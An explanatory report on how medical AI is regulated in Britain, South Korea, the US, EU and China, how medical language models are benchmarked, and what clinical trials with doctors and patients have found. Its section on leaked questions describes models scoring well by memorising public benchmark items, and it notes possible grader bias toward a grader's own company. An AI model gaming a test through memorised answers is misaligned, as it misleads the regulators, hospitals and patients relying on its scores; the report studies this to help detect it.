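The AI Airlock gives only limited evidence that any particular product is safe. The companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, and the MHRA does not treat their case studies as its policy (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*). Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The Airlock is more useful for finding which rules don't work. It will continue until 2029 with £1.2 million a year in funding. A version for mental health opened to applicants on 23 November 2026.

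The results also went to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the MHRA and published its recommendations on 10 September. They include a staged authorisation that the commission compares to an L-plate, the sign on a British learner driver's car (Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). The commission also wants stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and a way to tell patients when AI plays a part in their care, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The recommendations are not law, and the government has promised a formal response without giving a date.

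### South Korea's guideline for generative AI

South Korea is the only one of the four with a dedicated guideline for approving generative AI medical devices. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) published the guideline on 24 January 2025, and the law firm Shin & Kim calls it the first in the world (*식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표*, 2025).

The guideline from South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety covers generative AI for diagnosing or treating disease or predicting its course. The ministry set separate review criteria for products that contain a medical *foundation model*, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and products that don't. The second group presumably includes software built on a rented model, whose training the software's maker often can't document. The guideline also contains case studies and advice on drafting an application for approval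 (MFDS (2025)).

Makers must manage risks under an international standard that applies to all medical devices, and the guideline adds hazards typical of generative AI. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists output that may be fabricated, contradictory or irrelevant, or may give no sign of how uncertain it is. Other hazards come from the data, such as gaps, subjective entries and patients who differ from those in the training set.

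A maker can measure several of these hazards. To measure inconsistency, it could submit the record of the man with the cough 100 times and count how often tuberculosis is missing from the list. To test the uncertainty indicator, it could collect the answers that the product marks as 90% certain and check whether about 90% are right.

For clinical trials, Korean makers can also use *Guiding Principles for conducting Clinical Trial for Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices (MLMD)*, which the ministry (MFDS) wrote with Singapore's regulator (HSA). The principles apply to machine-learning devices in general. Under South Korea's new law on digital medical products, the ministry intends to accept more kinds of evidence, including data from everyday care and separate tests of a product's components.

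In April 2025, less than three months after the guideline, the ministry allowed Soombit.ai to begin the country's first clinical trial of generative software that drafts X-ray reports (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). About a year later it approved the company's AIRead-CXR, the first such product, as a Class III device, the second highest of Korea's four classes (The Biotech Review, *Beyond the Headline*). A second chest X-ray program, Deepnoid's M4CXR, won approval in the same class in June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*).

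Both products write text, but they are much easier to test than an AI adviser because every draft describes one image, and a radiologist can mark what the draft left out or made up. The approvals show that a regulator can assess free text when it can be checked against something else, in this case the X-ray.

### What the sample product would need in each country

The devices authorised outside China all have a narrower job than the sample product:

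| Product | Authorised | Task | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | European Union, 2025 | Answers doctors' clinical questions | A curated database |
| UpDoc | United States, December 2025 | Guides patients on insulin | A dosing plan set by a doctor |
| AIRead-CXR | South Korea, by April 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports | A single type of image |
| M4CXR | South Korea, June 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports | A single type of image |

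The sample product has no such limit, so its maker would probably have to bring more evidence than any of these companies. How much more depends on the country:

| | Route for the basic version | Likely clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China | None | None, though the CT variant needs a trial |
| United States | None if it meets the four exclusion criteria, otherwise probably De Novo | None, or a clinical study of its own |
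| European Union | Notified body, Class IIb or III | All three parts of the evaluation, normally with a new clinical investigation in Class III |
| Britain | European certificate or the 2002 rules | The European file, or less if the maker can justify Class I |
| South Korea | Approval by the MFDS | Tests for the hazards of generative AI and probably a trial |

In the United States, a small design change can take a product from facing no requirements to needing a clinical study. Equivalence would be hard to claim for a product meant to cover a whole hospital, since no predicate (an already authorized device used for comparison) has such a broad purpose, and UpDoc neither diagnoses nor chooses a treatment. The maker could start with a version for chest complaints, take it through De Novo, the route for devices without a predicate, and use it as a predicate for later products. Each new disease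 could still raise new safety questions, so the maker couldn't rely on equivalence alone to expand to the whole hospital.

In Europe, both the basic version and the CT variant need a full clinical evaluation. The CT variant also needs image tests in its file, but the hardest part for both is showing that the advice is right across hundreds of diseases.

### Early sale with monitoring, or trials first

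In its August paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a trial tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Trials can also bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument about versions is sound. A trial of the sample product could take two years, and by then its supplier might have replaced the model several times.

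The FDA has already moved some way in this direction with its TEMPO pilot, in which it can hold off enforcing some pre-sale requirements while makers collect data from real patients. It selected a therapy device from the company Limbic for the pilot (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes*). South Korea has shortened a different stage. Since January 2026, some new devices can reach hospitals in as few as 80 days instead of up to 490 (The Asia Business Daily, *Use of 'AI Medical Devices' in Hospitals Accelerated*).

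Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that some generative devices should start in Class III or face new and more rigorous approval. The best support for his view came from people who want more monitoring. They described gaps in monitoring that could leave patients with neither protection if regulators also dropped the trial. Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham said that many AI devices already on the market lacked sufficient oversight in use. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, pointed out that small and rural hospitals often don't have the data systems for monitoring. Dale Webster of Google explained that people still have to judge generative output, which makes large-scale checks slow and expensive.

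Suppose the sample product recommends a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 answers. A trial of 300 patients, with one answer each, would miss the fault about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the product went on sale and gave 100,000 answers a year, about 100 patients would get such a recommendation in the first year. Clinicians who monitored it by checking one answer in 100 would read 1,000 answers that year and still have a 37% chance of missing the fault.

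Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs about once in every 1,000. Monitoring after sale therefore takes as much checking as testing before sale, but it changes who pays for the checking and when, and it lets doctors act on the answers while the checking is under way.

Shadow deployment avoids much of this problem. If three county hospitals ran the sample product for a few months without showing its answers to treating doctors, other clinicians could review 3,000 answers about real patients. The maker would pay for the reviewers but wouldn't need to recruit patients or wait for a long trial, and it could repeat the exercise when the model changed. Such a trial run should be the minimum requirement before sale for any product that recommends drugs.

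It can't show what doctors do with the advice, because they never see it. The product has to enter real care to show that, and a limited start is safer than a national launch. Steven Posnack, another participant in the 2024 meeting, proposed such a "prescale" phase between approval and wide use, and the British L-plate is a similar idea. The permission should lapse unless the maker delivers the data by a fixed date. Otherwise the regulator would have to take the product away from hospitals that had come to depend on it, with little evidence to justify doing so.

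The patient app needs a trial first. Its answers go to the patient without a doctor checking them, so a wrong answer can do harm before anyone reviews it.

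## How medical language models are tested without patients

Before a maker asks hospitals to try its software, even in shadow mode, it can test the language model on prepared tasks. A set of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule is called a *benchmark*. Rerunning a benchmark takes few resources, so the maker can do it whenever the model changes.

| Test | What the model gets | Who scores it | Result |
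|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A question with a list of possible answers | A computer, using an answer key | Percentage correct |
| Written cases and conversations | A case or chat that needs a free-text reply | Doctors or an AI model, using criteria from doctors | Share of the available points |
| Record tasks | Notes, test results or messages from a patient's record | A computer or an AI model, depending on the task | Accuracy or an average rating |

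### Exam questions

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models score about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test can't help a hospital choose between them. *MEDIC* (2024) calls such exams "saturated" and increasingly disconnected from clinical work.

Multiple-choice answers also make the task easier than a doctor's. If an exam question about the man with the three-week cough offers tuberculosis as option C, the model only has to select it, whereas the sample product has to generate the diagnosis without a list. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* that a model can also pick the right letter through faulty reasoning. Researchers have still relied on these tests. Bedi and colleagues cite a finding that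 about 64% of evaluations in health care covered only licensing exams and diagnosis, and that 5% used real patient records.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a test called HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and was built with 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A conversation can have several messages, but the model being tested replies only to the last one. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks which of the doctors' criteria the reply meets.

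Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total points for all criteria with positive values.

OpenAI also publishes several other versions. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria on which several doctors agreed. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' own chats about patient care, documentation and medical research. MentalHealthBench followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these scores out of 100:

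| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 |

The same model scores 31.4 on one version of HealthBench and 95.5 on another, so a score means little unless the model's maker also names the version.

Newer models score higher. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the software company Vellum listed the model's HealthBench Professional score as 63.4, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had run the tests with the wrong settings, so the 63.4 may be out of date.

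Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while the version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI offers to clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The criteria favour replies that mention everything relevant, so a busy doctor's short reply may score low even if it is good. A score of 54 therefore doesn't mean that 46% of the advice is wrong. Bedi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the original HealthBench, saying that its criteria reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers.

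OpenAI now adjusts scores for the length of a model's replies. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged 2,894 characters, so its score fell from 56.6 to 54.0.

### How a good score can hide a dangerous omission

Suppose a county doctor describes the man with the cough and asks what to do next. The table shows how HealthBench's method would score two possible replies against criteria invented for this example.

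| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a sputum test for tuberculosis | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mentions lung cancer and plans a repeat scan | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Suggests a suitable antibiotic for pneumonia | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks about drug allergies | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains when the man should return urgently | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives clear reasons | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Orders tests he doesn't need | −4 | 0 | −4 |
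| Total | 36 available | 26 | 23 |
| Score | | 72% | 64% |

Reply A wins even though it doesn't include a test for tuberculosis, because it includes enough smaller items that are good practice but matter less here. If the man has tuberculosis, he could go home with an antibiotic that won't cure it and infect his family.

Averaging scores over many cases further hides dangerous mistakes. If a model scores 90% on 95 cases and 40% on five others where it misses a dangerous disease, its average is 87.5%. It would rank above a model that scores 85% on all 100 cases.

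Heavier weights can correct this. If the sputum test is worth 30 points instead of 10, the available total rises to 56, and Reply A drops to 46% while Reply B rises to 77%. Testers can also fail any reply that leaves out an essential step.

A worst-case score shows whether a model answers inconsistently. The tester asks the same question several times and keeps the lowest score. If a model's reply is perfect four times out of five but leaves out the sputum test once, its average score is 94% and its worst is 72%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the worst-case scores of early-2025 models on HealthBench were a third lower than their average scores. Models were unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information.

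### Two Chinese benchmarks

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark, developed by Wang and colleagues, has 2,069 open questions from 26 hospital departments. The questions were written mainly for Chinese medicine, and 32 specialists developed and reviewed them. Of the benchmark's 30 criteria, 17 cover safety and 13 cover effectiveness. Eight of the safety criteria cover things a doctor must not do, such as giving codeine to a child, and a reply either passes or fails each one. Other criteria allow partial marks. Each question has a weight from 1 to 5, based on how serious the clinical risk is.

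The six models in the study, all from mid-2025 or earlier, averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and their performance fell by 13.3% in high-risk cases. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.48 out of 1 on accounting for severe allergies. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, ranked first overall by a wide margin. It scored 0.99 on fatal drug interactions, and o3 came second with 0.67. However, MedGPT's maker, Medlinker, employs the study's first author and several co-authors, so outsiders would need to repeat the test before a hospital relied on that ranking.

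*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with over 700,000 tasks from 24 main specialties and 91 subspecialties. Clinicians from more than 500 institutions reviewed the tasks, which follow Chinese clinical guidelines and the National Health Commission's list of uses for AI. The benchmark has separate sections for language models, for models that also read images, and for *agents*, which are systems that let a model use tools, plan in steps and check its work. It includes both multiple-choice and free-text questions. To prevent a model from scoring points by memorising answer letters, the testers shuffle the options and give credit only if the model answers correctly in every order.

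Ding and colleagues tested models available in late 2025. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.5 out of 100. The language models averaged 18.4 for safety and ethics, compared with 73.4 for agents built on the same kinds of model.

That gap is hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues say both groups faced the same safety tasks, but they also describe separate test sets for agents. They limited the language models to 512 tokens per answer, or a few hundred words, which may have cut off warnings at the end. So the average of 18.4 is weak evidence of how safely these models would behave in a hospital without that limit.

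### Tasks from patient records

Exam writers leave out the abbreviations, contradictions and irrelevant old results found in real patient records. To include them, Bedi and colleagues assembled the MedHELM benchmark from 35 smaller ones, 12 of them newly built from patient records. They worked with 29 clinicians to divide medical work into 121 tasks, including writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes.

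A computer scores the 22 benchmarks that have fixed answers. For the 13 that need free-text answers, a "jury" of three language models rates each reply. A full run cost about $800 to $1,800 per model at May 2025 prices, far less than even a small clinical trial.

The published scores cover nine models from early 2025 or earlier, so they are mainly useful for comparing how models perform on different kinds of work. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 out of 1 on communicating with patients, 0.61 to 0.76 on decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. A model that communicates well with patients may still be mediocre at choosing their treatment.

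A model's ranking can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the top of MedHELM, where it won 64% of its head-to-head comparisons. The same version came last in the Chinese dual-track test, scoring 0.01 on fatal drug interactions and no higher than 0.37 on any criterion. Different languages and tasks could explain part of the gap, but scores this low on every criterion suggest a problem with the test settings.

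In the most recent tests, which OpenAI reported in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked through a doctor's inbox using simulated records. In one task, it read a child's fracture notes and weight, then drafted instructions for giving ibuprofen. Reviewers rated its work clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks, according to Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*. At that rate, if a hospital gave the model 1,000 tasks a day, its work on about ten would not be rated safe. The design relies on clinicians to catch these errors before signing.

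A model that responds safely in a chat may still work poorly with medical records. *MEDIC* found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often failed to spot factual errors in clinical documents.

### NOHARM: measuring harm in real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried to measure how often a model's advice could hurt someone. They started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford from 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They chose 100 of these cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. They also made ten variants of each case by altering facts that shouldn't affect the advice, which gave 1,100 tasks including the originals.

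The scoring list contains 4,249 possible actions, merged from the good and bad suggestions that eight language models were asked to give for each case. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an *error of omission*, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an *error of commission*. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

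The test covered twenty recent language models and four clinical search tools, most of them tested in May and June 2026. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The search tools, which look up medical literature before answering, made the fewest severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

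Wu and colleagues combine both types of error in one score. *Precision* is the share of the model's recommendations that are appropriate, and *recall* is the share of the necessary actions that it includes, with serious errors counting more in both. If precision is 90% and recall is 60%, the combined score, called F1, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 72%. A model can't get a high score by giving a short, correct answer that omits half of the necessary care, or by recommending every available test.

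These rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. Real doctors would fill some of the gaps. The grading was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the model only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some models may have treated as outside the question. The general models improved when the researchers used a prompt that encouraged complete answers. But requiring three doctors to agree on "severe" probably lowered the rates.

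The cases were mostly puzzling, non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics, so the results may not carry over to a county hospital's wards. Other studies used different definitions and found different rates. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues judged 5% to 13% of replies to 222 patient questions unsafe.

### Leaked questions

Anyone can download HealthBench, so its conversations may end up in a new model's training data. The model could then score well by remembering the criteria. To show how a tester might notice this, Wu and colleagues had two models memorise the public part of NOHARM. Both became nearly perfect on it but not on the part the researchers had kept private. None of the models in the main test showed this pattern.

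MedBench's organisers keep the answers on their own servers, and about every three months they draw a new selection of questions. Of MedHELM's 35 benchmarks, 14 are private. A drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

Even a model that has never seen the questions may depend on their exact wording. All the models in NOHARM did worse on variants of the cases than on the originals. *No-Harm-Jury* reports a worse result from Pan and colleagues, who found that 94% of previously correct answers failed robustness tests.

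### AI graders and their limits

Doctors can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so most of these benchmarks use AI graders. Researchers check the graders against doctors with a measure such as *kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. NOHARM's grader had a kappa of 0.80 with doctors, compared with 0.78 between doctors. MedBench's grader exceeded 0.82 on key tasks. HealthBench's grader also agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

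The evidence for MedHELM's jury is weaker than its headline result suggests. The jury's agreement with clinicians scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while the clinicians' agreement with each other scored 0.43. But the comparison covered only 56 replies, and the jury's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. On one of the two sets of replies, the jury agreed with the clinicians less than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.31 against 0.46.

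What the grader has to judge also matters. NOHARM's grader mostly checks whether a reply contains an action from the doctors' list, such as "order a chest X-ray". MedHELM's jury rates the quality of a whole reply, which is harder and more subjective. The sample product's maker would do better to use a grader for narrow questions and have doctors read a sample of the replies, especially those that score well.

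A grader might also give higher scores to models from its own company. OpenAI uses its own model to grade its products on HealthBench. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias on NOHARM by also grading with Claude and Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's models still scored highest. This is reassuring for NOHARM, but other benchmarks would need the same check.

Scores can mislead if the criteria are bad, even when the grader applies them correctly. Eight language models proposed the possible actions in NOHARM, which doctors then reviewed, so the list could be missing a step that none of the models thought of. A new model that also overlooked such a step would lose no points.

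### Whose medicine counts as correct

Doctors agree more about single actions than about whole answers. In NOHARM, the three ratings fell within a narrow range for 95.5% of the actions that the doctors considered clearly right or wrong. That figure excludes uncertain actions, which are much of what makes medicine difficult. The MedHELM clinicians, who rated whole replies, agreed far less.

Practice also differs between countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *CMB* that translated English tests can fit Chinese medicine badly, partly because traditional Chinese medicine has a large role in China. Tuberculosis is also far more common in China than in the United States, so an American panel might accept a treatment plan that leaves out the sputum test for the man with the cough, while a Chinese panel should not.

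A Chinese benchmark doesn't entirely solve this for a county hospital. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that MedBench draws mainly on large hospitals and academic centres and doesn't fully reflect places with fewer resources. The best answer in a Shanghai hospital may involve a scan that the county hospital can't do.

### What developers say in defence of benchmarks

Developers argue that nobody could run a trial for every version of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. It says doctors have reviewed over 700,000 sample replies and that their comments become scoring criteria. A benchmark then gives engineers a result within days, so they can fix a fault before release.

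Benchmarks can also measure progress. GPT-4o scored 0% on HealthBench Hard when OpenAI created the benchmark, and later models had reached 40% by the time The Cognitive Revolution interviewed OpenAI's Karan Singhal in *Universal Medical Intelligence*.

To answer the objection that scores are artificial, OpenAI had doctors compare replies directly. Some doctors answered health questions without using AI, and others rated 3,500 replies by doctors and models. The raters scored GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the doctors' and found fewer missed warning signs in them. OpenAI also says the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months.

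The doctors' comparison is the better evidence because they didn't judge the replies by a points system alone. But OpenAI ran the study on its own product, and a good written reply is only part of care. The 71% figure is harder to use because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a monitor that looks for false statements won't detect a missing tuberculosis test.

Wu and colleagues add that experts who review a sample of replies by hand can't systematically find rare, severe failures or keep up with new models. They're right that manual review is too slow, but their own 100 base cases are too few to cover the rare diseases found across a whole hospital, and variants of the same case don't add new diseases.

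### Where a score could fit in an application

It is unclear whether any regulator accepts a score on one of these benchmarks as evidence for approval. Ding and colleagues say that "regulatory stakeholders" already use MedBench as a reference, but they don't name an application for approval in which a score was accepted as evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest only that automated safety audits may become a standard part of clearance.

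Benchmark scores fit most naturally into the technical testing that comes before clinical evidence. In China this would be the algorithm test, for which reviewers already allow independent databases that are closed to the public. HealthBench would not meet that condition, but MedBench comes much closer because its questions are hidden and change. In Europe a maker could use a benchmark to support its claim of technical performance. In the United States a benchmark could serve as the set of test cases that the FDA's August discussion paper proposes.

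The maker of the sample product couldn't rely on a published score, because such scores usually come from testing a model on its own. The product adds its own instructions and a link to the hospital's records, and either can change the advice. In NOHARM, the prompt that improved the general models' results worsened those of the clinical search tools. Results were also lower when testers typed a subset of the cases into finished products by hand than in automated tests, though the two kinds of test took place on different dates.

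The maker could choose the cases that matter for the product's intended purpose, set a limit for severe omissions in advance, and report every one it finds alongside the average score. This would help a regulator decide whether the product is ready for a trial. The trial would still be necessary, because Chinese reviewers want endpoints from clinical use and a benchmark can't show whether a doctor notices what the model left out.

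## What trials with doctors and patients have found

A model's good answer helps a patient only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials of doctors using a model, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Researchers have since run trials in working clinics, and some have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

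### Fewer errors at clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 it added a program called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its electronic records. The program reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may ignore. AI Consult checks the clinician's decisions, whereas the sample product proposes a diagnosis.

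*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave a random half of its clinicians access to the program. For the other half, the program ran without showing its warnings. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which visits had used AI, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results for the main seven-week period.

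| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Treatment errors were still very common with the program. Avoiding one every 13.9 visits means 7.2 fewer per 100 visits. If that is a 12.7% reduction, clinicians without the program made treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits, and those with it in about 49.

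The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians who ignored warnings and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from 35–40% to 20%. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the program and 13.0 minutes without it.

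However, the panel judged records and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make care look better. Panel doctors also often disagreed about whether a treatment error had occurred, with a kappa of only 0.22. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employs several of its authors.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. Korom and colleagues found no cases of harm caused by the program's advice, but two patients died after visits in which it had raised red warnings. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had no access to the program. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had access but may not have seen the warnings because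 the display was still unreliable.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested almost the same program in a registered trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know the group assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

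The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases qualified.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the program while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

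The trial therefore didn't show that patients did better, though it leaves room for a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A more modest fall, from 2% to 1.5%, takes far more patients. The usual formula for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.015, this gives 7.84 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients in each group. The team increased that number by 50% because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and it also allowed for losing contact with 10% of patients. The two groups together would therefore need about 36,000 patients. A trial might need more than 100,000 to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital stays.

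The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified 28% of the time. Penda added no incentives to use the program in this trial. The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because clinicians ignored good advice.

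Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home, where the defect might not have caused obvious trouble within 14 days.

Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so nobody had to apply for permission to test it as a device. Device law therefore didn't require the AI Consult trial, which was one of the most thorough trials of a medical language model.

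### Where patients and chatbots misunderstood each other

The patient app has no clinician to collect the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested language models in that situation. In 2024 the researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could talk to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The team registered the design in advance but added the tests of the models alone later.

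The models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. In conversation with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used a model included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants with a model did about as well as the control group at deciding what to do next.

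The first loss happened mostly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The man with the three-week cough might type "I have a cough" and never mention the fever, because he doesn't know it matters.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants kept about 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

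The participants weren't ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less carefully. The three models are also old, and a current model may well ask better questions, but its maker would have to test that with people. When the team replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients found a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results didn't predict where real people had trouble.

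### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors are better placed than patients to reject a bad suggestion from AI. Researchers measure how often doctors do so by deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

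Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points for reasoning and 18 for the first-choice diagnosis. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did not affect reasoning scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points on average.

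No group in that trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what they managed unaided. The review also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, which matters in a county hospital with few specialists.

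Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what leads doctors to drop their own answer for a language model's. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the model's answer and its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

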